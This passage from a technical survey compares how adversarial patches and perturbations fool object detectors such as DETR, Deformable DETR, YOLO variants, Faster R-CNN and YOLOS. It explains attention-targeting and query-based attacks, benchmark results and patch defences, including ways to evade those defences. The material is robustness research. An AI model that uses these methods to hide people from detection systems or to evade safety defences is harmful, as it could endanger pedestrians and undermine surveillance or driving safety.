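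Lee and Kolter suspect that training the patch on false labels is itself a weak objective, because once the detector recognises the patch, continuing to report the real objects adds little to the loss. Labarbarie and colleagues' later test on YOLOv2 fits this explanation. When they ignored boxes on the patch, DPatch lowered AP on people by only about one point. Neither test used Faster R-CNN, so it remains unclear how well DPatch works on that detector with valid colours.

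More recent attacks use valid colours and still severely reduce Faster R-CNN's accuracy. TriPatch, the 2026 attack described earlier, cut the detector's mAP by more than 70% on both INRIA Person and COCO.

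## DETR: attention and object queries

A patch's influence weakens with distance in DETR's convolutional backbone, as it does in the other detectors, but the transformer that follows can carry information between any two parts of the image in one step. A small patch in a corner could therefore disrupt detections across the whole image. How easily it can do so depends on how the detector calculates attention weights, which differs between DETR and its successor, Deformable DETR.

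### The attention formula

DETR's backbone reduces an 800 × 800 image to a grid of 25 × 25 cells, and the transformer treats these 625 cells as tokens. Each token is a list of numbers. Multiplying it by three learned matrices gives three new lists, called a query, a key and a value. One token's query and another token's key determine how much the first takes from the second, and the value is the content it takes. With one token per row,

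Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query or key. For a single query q, the calculation has three steps:

1. Score every key. The score of key kᵢ is sᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d, where the dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results.
2. Turn the scores into attention weights with the softmax, aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ). The weights are all positive and sum to 1.
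3. Multiply each value by its weight and add them up.

Each layer runs several copies of this calculation, called heads, each with its own matrices. The encoder, which is the first half of the transformer, computes its queries, keys and values from the image tokens. In the decoder, DETR's 100 object queries act as the queries. They collect information from the image tokens and exchange information with one another.

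Because the softmax exponentiates scores, one key can receive most of the attention weight. Suppose 624 of the 625 keys have the same score for some query and the remaining key scores Δ higher. That key's weight is exp(Δ) / (exp(Δ) + 624).

| Lead over the other keys | Share of the query's attention |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16% |
| 1 | 0.43% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 6.4 | About half |
| 8 | 83% |
| 11.0 | 99% |

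If a patched token's key scores highest and a query gives it 99% of its attention, the query receives almost only the patch's content. The other 624 tokens, including those on the object, share the remaining 1%. If the same key scores highest for every query, the patch's content spreads to every token in the image. Each encoder layer adds the attention output to the token's existing content, so some of the original content survives, but the token gains almost no information about the rest of the scene.

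More tokens offer little protection. DETR's DC5 models double the resolution of the feature map, which gives 2,500 tokens for the same image. A key then needs a lead of 7.8 to take half the attention and 12.4 to take 99%, only 1.4 more in each case than at the standard resolution.

### Why ordinary attacks mostly miss the attention weights

In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) developed an attack called Attention-Fool that tries to give a patched token this kind of lead. They first asked why ordinary patch attacks don't find the weakness.

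A patch can affect an attention layer's output by changing the values or by changing the weights. Write X for the tokens, A for the attention weights and W for the matrix that produces the values, so that the output is A X W. By the product rule, its gradient has two parts:

[ (∇A) X + A (∇X) ] W

Lovisotto and colleagues measured the gradient's effect through the attention weights and through the values in trained image transformers. The effect through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller. An attack that follows the ordinary gradient therefore makes little use of the attention weights and works mainly through the values.

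The reason is the softmax, where the slope of a weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a), as for the sigmoid discussed earlier. For a key with an even share of 1/625, the slope is 0.0016, compared with 0.25 for a key that already has half the attention. Raising the first key's score from a lead of 0 to a lead of 1 increases its weight by only about a quarter of a percentage point. An attacker following the gradient therefore has little indication that a lead of 11 would draw nearly all of the layer's attention to that key.

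In DETR, however, the factor varies by layer. Averaged over 100 images on one DETR model, it was between 25 and 30 in the second and third encoder layers but only about 5 in the first, the layer Attention-Fool attacks. Small softmax gradients therefore probably don't fully explain why ordinary attacks do worse on DETR. Another reason may be that the gradients of an ordinary loss have to pass back from the final output through every later layer, while Attention-Fool's loss is computed directly at the first layer.

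### Three conditions for the weakness

To find out when one token can capture the attention, Lovisotto and colleagues built a small artificial attention layer with random tokens. The attacker could change each number in one token by at most ε, and succeeded if at least 95% of the queries gave that token at least 99% of their attention. The attack needed a smaller ε under three conditions:

- **Large query and key matrices**, which amplify a small change in the token.
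- **Long queries and keys**, because small changes in many entries add up.
- **Tokens whose average is far from zero**, which separates the queries and the keys into two distant clusters.

The last condition matters because moving a key by δ changes its score for a query q by q · δ / √d. If the queries are scattered in all directions, any δ raises the score for some and lowers it for others. But if they sit together in a distant cluster, they all lie in roughly the same direction from the key, so the attacker can raise the score for every query with a single move.

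Trained models tend to meet these conditions. In DETR's encoder, the combined query and key matrices could stretch a vector by a factor of at most about 1.3 before training, and by a maximum of 7.9 to 49.8 afterwards, depending on the layer. The first layer had the lowest maximum after training, so this stretching doesn't explain why it makes a good target. Lovisotto and colleagues chose it because they suspected that the values it receives from the backbone are unusually large, but they didn't test this separately.

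### Attention-Fool on DETR

Attention-Fool maximises the average score of one chosen key i* over all n queries:

L = (1/n) Σⱼ sⱼ,ᵢ*

Because L uses the scores before the softmax, its gradient doesn't vanish when the key's weight is tiny. For DETR, Lovisotto and colleagues calculated L for every head in the first encoder layer and used the largest value. They combined it with an ordinary classification loss that pushes detections towards the background class, which makes this a hiding attack.

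They tested four DETR models on 100 COCO images, scaled so that the shorter side was 800 pixels. They always centred the patch near pixel (80, 80), in the top-left corner, and the chosen key was the token at that spot. The largest patch, 64 × 64 pixels, covered less than 0.64% of the image. They left out boxes that lay mostly under the patch, so the scores reflect damage elsewhere. The table gives the remaining mAP, averaged over IoU thresholds.

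| Patch and loss | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, DC5 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-101, DC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 53.00% | 54.25% | 54.41% | 56.74% |
| 64 × 64, ordinary loss | 34.91% | 17.67% | 31.76% | 34.71% |
| 64 × 64, attention loss | 29.52% | 15.03% | 2.05% | 10.18% |
| 64 × 64, both | 21.03% | 7.34% | 2.07% | 4.19% |
| 48 × 48, ordinary loss | 42.08% | 27.69% | 37.89% | 41.32% |
| 48 × 48, attention loss | 42.19% | 32.60% | 12.85% | 17.55% |
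| 48 × 48, both | 34.88% | 18.94% | 9.80% | 17.05% |

On the ResNet-101 model, the 64 × 64 patch with both losses cut mAP from 54.41% to 2.07%, so the detector missed nearly everything. The ordinary loss alone cut it only to 31.76%. The attention loss alone did as well as both together, even though it doesn't use the detector's output, which is strong evidence that misdirected attention is enough to disable this model.

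Lovisotto and colleagues confirmed that the damage came through a single token. They ran the detector on each patched image but replaced the targeted cell of the feature map with the same cell from the unpatched image. On the ResNet-101 model, mAP recovered from 2.07% to 48.85%. For the patch computed with the ordinary loss, the same replacement raised mAP only from 31.76% to 33.35%, so that patch worked mostly through other tokens.

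The ResNet-50 model held up much better, at 21.03%. All four models have the same kind of detection head, so the difference must come from the backbone or from what the transformer learned on top of it. The order of the models also depends on the attack, so a study using only one of the two attacks would have reached the wrong conclusion about which DETR is safest. With the ordinary loss and a 64 × 64 patch, the ResNet-50 DC5 model was by far the weakest of the four, but with the attention loss, the weakest was the ResNet-101 model without DC5.

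These results come from a digital setting that favours the attacker. Each patch was optimised for one image over 1,000 steps, with full access to the model, and sat at a fixed position that lined up with a known token. Nobody printed the patches or optimised them to work under changes in angle, size or light. The 100 images were also unusual, since the ResNet-50 model scores 53% on them but about 42% on the full COCO validation set. The fall from 54% to 2% is too large for sampling error to explain, but the smaller differences in the table are less certain.

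### What the classifier tests add

Lovisotto and colleagues also attacked transformers that classify whole images, using 1,000 images and a patch covering at most 0.5% of each. The results support the idea that attention carries a patch's effect equally well over any distance. Moving the patch from the corner to the centre cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, from 49.0% to 31.1%. The accuracy of ViT-B, a transformer, was 0.1% with the patch in the corner and 0.2% with it in the centre.

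The tests also show that a weak attack can easily make a transformer look robust. Adding momentum, which carries part of each optimiser step into the next, reduced the accuracy of another transformer, DeiT-T, from 19.8% to 1.5%. Without momentum, the attention loss reduced it only to between 11.7% and 13.1%. When Lovisotto and colleagues left out a step that puts the heads' scores on a common scale, the attention loss nearly stopped working, and ViT-B kept more than 80% of its accuracy.

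Some recent defences look for tokens that draw abnormally high attention from across the image and suppress them. *Adversarial Decoys* (Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and Buttazzo, 2026) describes a way to evade these defences by adding separate patches that draw the attention, and so the defence, to other tokens. The paper concerns vision transformers in general, so it leaves open how well such defences or decoys would work on DETR.

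### Deformable attention

Attention-Fool depends on comparing every query with every key. *Deformable DETR* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2020) drops that comparison where the transformer processes the image, mainly to increase speed and shorten training. Comparing all pairs of tokens takes a great deal of computation on fine feature maps, and the original DETR needed about 500 passes through the training images, ten times as many as Deformable DETR.

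In deformable attention, each query reads the feature map at a few points near a reference position p. For one head, leaving out the final matrix, the output is

Σₖ Aₖ · W x(p + Δpₖ)

where x(p + Δpₖ) is the content of the feature map at the k-th sampled point, Δpₖ is that point's offset from p, and Aₖ is its weight. The network calculates both the offsets and the weights from the query token alone. The usual setting is four points on each of four feature maps, which gives 16 points per head and 128 over eight heads. For a 768 × 768 image the four maps have 12,240 cells in total, so each query samples only about 1% as many points as there are cells.

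The layer doesn't use keys to set attention weights, so a patched token can't raise its own weight by changing its key. The token affects a query only if the query samples the token's location. To disrupt attention across the whole image, the attacker has to alter the other tokens so that they sample the wrong places. The patch could do this through the backbone, whose receptive field overlaps many cells, or step by step as altered tokens influence others in later layers. We therefore can't infer much about Deformable DETR from the large drop on the ResNet-101 DETR. Object queries still use dot-product attention among themselves, but a patch can affect that step only by first changing the information an object query has sampled from the image.

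Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*. They computed patches on 360 COCO images and measured Deformable DETR's AP on 40. Of the five attacks, one followed Attention-Fool's approach and four targeted the sampling points, called "pointers" in the paper. Alam, Tarchoun and colleagues (2025) published a revised version as *Adversarial Attention Deficit*, and its supplement gives exact figures for two ways of placing the patches. Without an attack, AP was about 50%.

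| Attack | AP, patches spread evenly | AP, patches placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Modelled on Attention-Fool | 40.5% | 49.0% |
| Pull the pointers towards chosen spots | 5.5% | 22.1% |
| Push the pointers away from chosen spots | 3.2% | 12.7% |
| One kind of patch that attracts pointers and raises the detector's error | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| One patch that redirects pointers to a second, which raises the error | 0.1% | 0.3% |

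The attack modelled on Attention-Fool had little effect, as expected from the formula, but deformable attention has its own weakness. The last two attacks reduced AP to zero with patches covering less than 0.4% of the image. Models with more attention layers were harder to attack.

Pushing the pointers away from chosen spots did more damage than pulling them towards those spots. Neither attack uses the detector's output, so disturbing where the queries sample does harm by itself, whatever they end up sampling. The two strongest attacks also raise the detector's training loss, which makes it harder to tell how much the pointers add. None of the five attacks is described as using that loss alone, so an ordinary patch that did might have caused nearly as much damage.

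The experiment was also limited by its small test set of forty images. The formula for adding the patch sets no bound on its pixel values, so the patch may have colours that no printer or screen could show, as DPatch did. Alam and colleagues suggest that an attacker could wear such a patch on a T-shirt, but they tested it only digitally.

They also attacked MVDeTr, which locates people on the ground by using deformable attention to sample from seven camera views. With the total patch area held constant, detection accuracy was 63.7% with pairs of patches in one camera's view, 8.7% with pairs in four views, and zero with pairs in all seven. Attention also let the patches affect the other views, even though combining cameras should help when one is deceived.

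### Whole-image perturbations on detection transformers

More recent attacks on detection transformers have mostly perturbed the whole image instead of using a patch. In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve of these models on COCO, changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. The "attention" in the title refers to a map that the attack learns for each image, not to the detector's own attention. This map strengthens the perturbation at some pixels and weakens it at others.

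They ran a general attack meant to spoil every detection, a version that hides objects and a version that creates false ones. The table gives the remaining mAP for six of the twelve models.

| Detector | No attack | General | Hiding | False objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1% | 4.1% | 4.5% | 9.8% |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 11.3% |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5% | 4.8% | 1.5% | 7.1% |
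| AlignDETR | 51.4% | 18.1% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Swin-L | 56.8% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 8.6% |
| DETA | 62.9% | 25.6% | 3.7% | 4.3% |

AlignDETR and DETA look fairly robust to the general attack, but the hiding attack removes nearly all of their accuracy. Adding the learned map made the attack about 15% more effective on average across the twelve models, so most of the damage came from following ordinary gradients, which Lovisotto and colleagues found inadequate for patches. The two findings are compatible because a whole-image perturbation can alter every token's values directly, whereas a small patch has to rely on attention to reach distant tokens.

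For the same reason, Yahn and colleagues' comparison on DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone, 4.1% for their attack and 21.0% for Attention-Fool, is weak evidence of which method is better.

Their results conflict with the supplement to *Adversarial Attention Deficit*, which reports that whole-image noise of up to 32 levels out of 255 had no effect on Deformable DETR, and that noise of 64 levels lowered AP only from 50.0% to 46.9%. These limits may apply to pixel values after the usual rescaling, in which case 64 levels would correspond to about 14 in the original image. Even that is more than Yahn and colleagues used to cut mAP from 44.5% to 4.8%. The noise was most likely poorly optimised, so its failure isn't good evidence that transformers resist this kind of attack.

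Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, compared the same four kinds of DETR as Lovisotto and colleagues, but they perturbed whole images and used far more of them (the 5,000 validation images of COCO and 1,871 road scenes from KITTI). The table gives AP under the stronger of two settings of PGD, a standard attack that takes repeated small steps along the gradient, and under an attack they designed for DETR.

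| DETR model | COCO: no attack | PGD | Their attack | KITTI: no attack | PGD | Their attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 7.0% | 8.4% | 37.8% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| ResNet-50, DC5 | 43.3% | 7.3% | 4.7% | 35.2% | 3.1% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 43.5% | 6.0% | 6.3% | 36.7% | 2.3% | 6.1% |
| ResNet-101, DC5 | 44.9% | 6.3% | 3.4% | 38.3% | 3.2% | 6.5% |

DETR learns during training to produce a full set of boxes after every decoder layer, and the attack exploits this by disrupting the boxes at each layer. On COCO it roughly matched PGD with less visible changes, but on KITTI it was weaker.

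Under PGD, which perturbs the whole image, the four models each kept between 14% and 17% of their AP on COCO. With the 64 × 64 Attention-Fool patch, the ResNet-50 model kept 40% and the ResNet-101 model 4%. The backbone therefore made a large difference against the patch but hardly any against PGD.

The perturbations also transferred well between the four DETR models. When images were perturbed to attack one DETR using PGD at its weaker setting, the others lost 94% to 109% as many points of AP on COCO as the target did. Faster R-CNN lost only about half as many. On KITTI, Faster R-CNN lost 78% as many points as the ResNet-50 DETR that the images were perturbed to attack. But Faster R-CNN started from a much higher AP there (55.3%), so it lost about 47% of its AP, while the DETR lost 88%. The attack evidently exploits something that DETR models share, though their similar backbones may contribute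 as much as the transformer.

Both teams also published pictures of DETR's attention in the last encoder layer. On a normal image, the attention outlines the object, and under attack the outline shrinks or disappears. In two cases where the attack by Yahn and colleagues failed, the outline remained. The pictures show that attention and detection fail together, but not which failure causes the other, because altered tokens would change the attention in any case.

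### Set prediction without NMS

DETR is also distinctive in not needing NMS, because training pairs each true object with a single slot. Carion and colleagues define the best pairing as the one with the lowest total matching cost. A slot's cost is lower when it gives the right class a higher probability and its box fits the object better.

DETR doesn't use non-maximum suppression (NMS), which simplifies the attacker's calculation in one respect, because the attacker can compute gradients from the final output for all 100 object queries.

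However, the slot that reports an object can change during the attack. Object queries exchange information in the decoder, which helps the model avoid duplicates. If a patch stops one slot from detecting a pedestrian, another slot might detect her instead. An attack that lowers only the original slot's score could then fail, much as an attack on Faster R-CNN can fail when new proposals replace the suppressed ones. The hiding attack by Yahn and colleagues avoids this by using an empty list of true objects as its target, which pushes every slot towards "no object" at once.

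Like the YOLO versions without NMS, DETR might be easier to hide from because it has no duplicate boxes that could remain when one is suppressed, but the available evidence doesn't settle this. DETA, one of the twelve models, is a DETR variant that restores NMS. It kept the highest mAP under the general attack but only 3.7% under the hiding attack, about the same as models without NMS. DETA also differs from the other models in training and size, so these results don't isolate the effect of NMS.

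An attacker can't slow DETR down by flooding it with candidates, because it always processes 100 slots. An attacker can still add false boxes without displacing real ones, because most slots are free on a typical image. In tests by Yahn and colleagues, the hiding attack lowered mAP more than the false-object attack on 11 of the 12 models. This is partly because a false box lowers mAP only if it scores higher than some real ones.

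In some later designs, a patch could also influence the object queries before the decoder starts. DETR's own queries are the same for every image, but in the two-stage version of Deformable DETR that Zhu and colleagues describe, the encoder proposes boxes and the highest-scoring ones become the queries. As in Faster R-CNN, a patch could keep an object's box from being selected or fill the selection with false candidates. None of the experiments described here isolates this effect.

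## Patches computed for the detector under test

Lovisotto and colleagues used Attention-Fool to disable one DETR model almost completely, but they attacked no other kind of detector, so their results can't show whether DETR is easier to fool than YOLO or Faster R-CNN. A fair ranking needs the same attacks, images and scoring for every detector, with patches computed separately for each one. Zheng and colleagues' 2025 benchmark comes closest. They built it to test defences, but it includes scores for eleven undefended detectors from all four families, and a DETR-type detector did worst by a wide margin. But in a smaller 2026 study, which used attacks that don't need gradients, a transformer was the hardest detector to fool.

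### Eleven detectors, each with its own patches

Zheng and colleagues used 1,000 photographs of people from the test sets of INRIA Person and COCO, fitted them to 416 × 416 pixels and pasted a patch onto every labelled person. All the patches are universal, and all the attacks are white-box.

The eleven detectors include three from outside the four families. CenterNet finds objects through key points instead of preset boxes. RetinaNet is a one-stage detector with anchors and a feature pyramid. Mask R-CNN is Faster R-CNN with an extra branch that outlines each object's shape. The table gives AP50 on people, averaged over attacks, and the share of the unpatched score that remained.

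| Detector | No patch | With patches | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| "DDETR" | 92.23% | 4.56% | 4.9% |
| CenterNet | 92.10% | 14.66% | 15.9% |
| SSD | 81.28% | 16.59% | 20.4% |
| YOLOv2 | 82.19% | 21.73% | 26.4% |
| RetinaNet | 96.03% | 25.84% | 26.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 96.87% | 28.40% | 29.3% |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.20% | 28.89% | 29.7% |
| YOLOv4 | 94.36% | 39.97% | 42.4% |
| YOLOv5 | 94.90% | 46.03% | 48.5% |
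| Faster R-CNN | 96.92% | 46.37% | 47.8% |
| YOLOv7 | 95.58% | 65.14% | 68.2% |

The DETR-type model ranks last and YOLOv7 first, whether the measure is the remaining score, the share kept or the points lost. SSD's position is less certain because it started about 15 points below most of the others and lost fewer points (65) than RetinaNet (70), YOLOv3 (68) or Mask R-CNN (68).

A detector's family is a poor predictor of how much of its score it keeps. YOLO detectors kept between 26% and 68%, with later versions keeping more. Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN have almost the same design, yet one kept 30% and the other 48%. This suggests that smaller gaps in the table may have nothing to do with design.

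*DePatch* (2024) suggests that R-CNN detectors are relatively strong because they produce many more candidate boxes than YOLO and so have more chances to get one right. The benchmark gives this explanation little support. SSD also starts with thousands of boxes but kept only a fifth of its score, and Mask R-CNN generates proposals the same way as Faster R-CNN but did no better than YOLOv3.

The results also count against the conjecture that a separate objectness score makes a detector easier to attack. The five YOLO versions, which all have an objectness score, kept 43% of their scores on average, while the four other one-stage detectors (counting the DETR-type model, as Zheng and colleagues do) lack one and kept 17%. The two weakest detectors are the only two without preset boxes, which might contribute to their weakness. But they also differ from the rest in their backbones and training,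 and two detectors are too few to separate these causes.

The TriPatch results from Yan and colleagues, given earlier, only partly agree with this order. Among the five detectors that both studies tested, YOLOv2 kept the lowest score on both datasets, as in the benchmark, but Faster R-CNN kept the highest only on INRIA Person.

A patch also impairs detection just by covering part of a person, and the benchmark's scores include that effect. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measured it with grey and random-noise patches on COCO images. The grey patch left YOLOv5 with an mAP of 58.9%, SSD with 56.9% and Faster R-CNN with 47.0%. Random noise left them with 60.1%, 56.2% and 52.5%. YOLOv5 and SSD were less than 4 points apart with either patch, but 29 points apart with the benchmark's optimised patches. The two studies used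 different images and classes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the optimised patterns caused most of the 29-point gap.

### Which DETR, and which attacks?

"DDETR" usually stands for Deformable DETR, but Zheng and colleagues cite the original DETR paper for it and never specify the variant. The unpatched score of 92% would be plausible for either. The variant matters because the two models use different forms of attention, with different weaknesses. The benchmark can't show which mechanism failed, or even whether attention was responsible, because its patches sit on the person, where they can damage the backbone's features directly.

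The benchmark nominally includes 13 attacks, but according to the supplement by Zheng and colleagues, only eight ran on all eleven detectors. Those eight attacks account for 88 of the 94 patches. The other six patches come from five attacks and target only YOLOv2 or YOLOv3. If the averages included them, the ranking would be based on unequal sets of patches.

Judging by the published figures, the main comparison appears to leave out at least two of the five patches. AdvCloak, a patch in the style of the invisibility cloak by Wu and colleagues, left an AP of 4.17% on a detector protected by the SAC defence, but the lowest SAC result for any detector in the main comparison is 20.62%. AdvTshirt left an AP of 8.19% with the Adyolo defence, but the lowest Adyolo result in the main comparison is 26.59%.

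Several of the eight shared attacks are closely related. Three are versions of T-SEA that differ only in how they update the patch. To make patches transferable, T-SEA randomly varies the detector and cuts pieces out of the patch during optimisation. Two more attacks produce repeating textures, and one is the objectness attack by Thys and colleagues. The last two, GNAP and DM-NAP, must make the patch look like a dog, which weakens it considerably.

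| Attack | AP on people, no defence |
|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 33.89% |
| T-SEA | 36.57% |
| TC-EGA (texture) | 44.41% |
| DM-NAP (dog) | 71.23% |
| GNAP (dog) | 73.48% |

These figures don't fit the detector ranking. AP averages 51.9% across the five attacks but 30.74% across the eleven detectors. Even if the remaining three attacks had cut AP to zero, the average over all eight would still be 32.4%. The undefended scores must therefore come from a different mix of patches, possibly one without the dogs. The ranking is still meaningful if every detector was tested on the same mix, but the absolute scores depend on a selection that Zheng and colleagues don't explain.

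Results for a single attack, T-SEA, avoid this problem. With one patch, AP was 32.2% on YOLOv3 and 43.7% on Faster R-CNN, in the same order as the averages. Three patches lowered AP to 27.1% and 36.5%.

Most of these attack methods were developed on YOLO or Faster R-CNN. If they work better on those designs, the DETR-type model should have looked more robust than it is, so the choice of attacks is unlikely to explain its last place. YOLOv7's first place is less certain, because a detector can also score high when the patch was poorly optimised.

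### The ranking with a defence running

Nine of the defences in the benchmark try to find the patch and cover it before the detector processes the image. Three did clearly better than the rest. PAD uses a large segmentation model to look for regions that don't fit their surroundings, which takes about 30 seconds per image. NAPGuard is a detector trained to recognise patches. NutNet splits the image into blocks, reconstructs each one with a network trained only on ordinary image content, and masks the blocks it reconstructs badly.

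| Detector | No defence | PAD | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "DDETR" | 4.56% | 66.88% | 57.75% | 66.56% |
| CenterNet | 14.66% | 69.03% | 64.00% | 71.04% |
| SSD | 16.59% | 69.23% | 65.48% | 69.20% |
| YOLOv2 | 21.73% | 67.22% | 64.78% | 68.68% |
| RetinaNet | 25.84% | 81.26% | 76.36% | 82.75% |
| YOLOv3 | 28.40% | 86.65% | 88.50% | 85.42% |
| Mask R-CNN | 28.89% | 83.01% | 84.48% | 86.80% |
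| YOLOv4 | 39.97% | 75.64% | 86.59% | 82.80% |
| YOLOv5 | 46.03% | 82.27% | 83.88% | 80.92% |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.37% | 80.14% | 85.81% | 83.95% |
| YOLOv7 | 65.14% | 75.95% | 77.74% | 63.66% |

Adding a defence changes the top of the ranking considerably. YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN rank in the middle without a defence, but each comes first under at least one. YOLOv7 drops from first to sixth under PAD and NAPGuard, and to last under NutNet. NutNet slightly lowered YOLOv7's score, and on images with no patch it cut the detector's AP from 95.6% to 87.2%, so it was covering ordinary parts of the picture that the detector needed.

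The four weakest detectors stay near the bottom under all three defences. SSD and YOLOv2 do so mainly because their scores are lower even without a patch. NutNet restores both to about 84% of their unpatched scores, but it restores the DETR-type model to only 72%. That model also has the lowest result for any single attack under eight of the nine defences. One attack left it with an AP of 6.4% under a defence called Zmask.

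Subtracting the undefended column from the others would probably overstate how much the defences help, because the defended and undefended scores seem to cover different patches. For the five attacks with separate figures, the defended scores average close to the overall ones (both are 76.5% for NutNet), but the undefended scores don't, as described above. Measured attack by attack, NutNet raised AP by 7 to 38 points, or about 25 on average, while subtracting the columns gives 46. PAD and NAPGuard raised AP by about 24 points on average.

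These patches were white-box attacks on the detector, computed without knowledge of the defence. When Zheng and colleagues computed new patches using knowledge of the defence, PAD remained fairly robust but several other defences failed, with SAC among the easiest to bypass. They attribute PAD's robustness to its segmentation model, which gives the attacker no easy gradient to follow. The defended ranking therefore applies only to an attacker who doesn't know which defence is running.

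The benchmark provides much less evidence about appearing attacks. Zheng and colleagues computed one patch to make YOLOv2 report a person and pasted it into INRIA images that contained no people. Its AP as a false "person" was 35.4% on YOLOv2, where a higher score means a stronger attack. PAD and NutNet both cut that to zero. The benchmark used the same patch on the other detectors, so their scores measure transfer from YOLOv2.

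### PatchBandit: an attack that sees only scores

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, compute patches for the detector under test without access to its weights. Their attack, PatchBandit, submits an image to the detector and reads the returned boxes, labels and confidence scores. The search runs on that same detector, so this is not a transfer attack.

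For each image, PatchBandit finds the class with the highest score and tries to suppress it. It starts with a small patch of random pixels and repeats three steps:

1. Choose a position from a grid. A simple statistical model, updated after every round, predicts which positions will lower the score most.
2. Add M random noise patterns ε to the patch θ, query the detector with each version and shift the patch towards the patterns that worked best: θ ← θ + (η/M) Σ rᵢεᵢ. Here η is the step size and rᵢ is the fall in the score under pattern i, standardised within the round.
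3. If progress has stalled, enlarge the patch.

The attack succeeds if the highest confidence of any box of the top class in the image drops by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or below. A changed label also counts, so the success rate includes mislabeled objects as well as hidden ones. In one example, the detector reports a boat as a cat with 92% confidence.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and YOLOS. YOLOS cuts the image into squares and feeds them into a vision transformer, without a convolutional backbone. Despite its name, it is not a version of YOLO.

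| | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | YOLOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, growing patch | 77.5% | 89.7% | 59.1% |
| Median patch area, growing patch | 8.32% | 0.92% | 8.32% |
| Success, fixed 80-pixel patch | 48.2% | 66.2% | 36.0% |
| Success, fixed 160-pixel patch | 71.1% | 79.6% | 55.4% |

The areas correspond to patches 120 pixels wide for YOLOv5 and YOLOS and 40 pixels wide for Faster R-CNN, in an image 416 pixels square. The order is the same at both fixed sizes, so the growing patch can't have caused it. On YOLOS, the success rate levelled off near 60% as the patch grew.

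The number of queries is harder to establish. The paper gives two medians for YOLOv5 (1,079 and 49) and two for Faster R-CNN (177 and 8). In both cases the larger is about 22 times the smaller, so the smaller is probably the number of search rounds, with about 22 queries in each. For YOLOS, both medians are 290. The attack on YOLOS needed roughly 6,400 queries if 290 is the number of rounds, far more than the attacks on the other two detectors, but fewer than the attack on YOLOv5 if 290 is the number of queries.

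A column labelled as the drop in confidence is also doubtful. It lists 0.075 for Faster R-CNN, although nearly 90% of attacks succeeded and each success requires a drop of at least 0.25. The values may instead be the confidence that remained, since they generally rise as the success rate falls. The success rates are safer to compare.

Some of the successes probably happened because the patch covered the object. A 160-pixel patch hides 15% of the image, enough to cover a small object, and the comparison includes no plain patch of the same size. The results with a printed patch were less convincing. YOLOv5 mislabeled the bottle in two of four photographs. In the other two it still reported a bottle, once with a confidence of 0.81, but drew the box in the wrong place.

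### Why a search might rank transformers differently

The benchmark ranks a transformer as the easiest detector to fool, while PatchBandit ranks one as the hardest. The search method could explain part of this difference. A patch 120 pixels wide has 43,200 colour values. A white-box attack calculates the effect of each value exactly, while PatchBandit estimates all the effects from a few random patterns per round. With 20 patterns, the correlation between the estimated direction and the true gradient would typically be about √(20 / 43,200), or 0.02. Many such steps can still add up, but a detector that requires a precise pattern will take longer to fool.

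Patch attacks on transformers may require access to the model's internals. Lovisotto and colleagues found that attacks that follow the ordinary gradient make little use of the attention weights. An attacker who sees only the detector's output has to search with a noisy estimate of that same gradient. Attention-Fool targets the attention scores directly, which this attacker can't do.

*Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (2022) also points out that an attacker who queries a detector usually sees only the boxes left after NMS and the score of each box's top label. The attacker can't see whether a patch is making progress against the boxes NMS removed. This should hinder a search on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN more than one on YOLOS, which doesn't use NMS, so it can't explain why YOLOS resisted the attack best.

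A search could also make a transformer look weaker than it does under a gradient attack. PatchBandit standardises the scores within each round, so a tiny fall in confidence guides the search just as well as a large one. It would therefore keep updating the patch even when the gradient is too small for a gradient attack to make progress, which may be why the attack on a Swin backbone described earlier failed. Which method makes transformers look weaker depends on how well each attack is tuned.

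Two studies of whole-image perturbations also suggest that rankings depend on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues found that robustness to white-box attacks did not correlate with robustness to black-box ones, in which the attacker has no access to the detector's internals. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used other detectors to construct a perturbation, then refined it with a few queries to the target. The table gives the share of attacks that made objects vanish.

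| Detectors used to build the attack | RetinaNet | RepPoints | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 86% | 74% |
| 3 | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% | 99% |

Deformable DETR looked the most robust against the weakest attack, but the difference disappeared under a stronger attack. YOLOS's advantage over YOLOv5 might also disappear if the attack had a larger query budget.

However, the benchmark and PatchBandit also disagree about convolutional detectors. YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN tied in the benchmark, but PatchBandit fooled Faster R-CNN more often than YOLOv5, and with a patch a ninth of the area. Reasons specific to attention can't explain this. The two studies also used different attacks and different transformer models. Zheng and colleagues hid people with one universal patch per attack, fixed to the body, while PatchBandit fitted a new patch to each image, chose where to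 put it and attacked whichever class scored highest. Neither study ran both attacks on the same YOLOS and the same images, which would show how much PatchBandit's search contributes.

### A four-detector comparison from 2026

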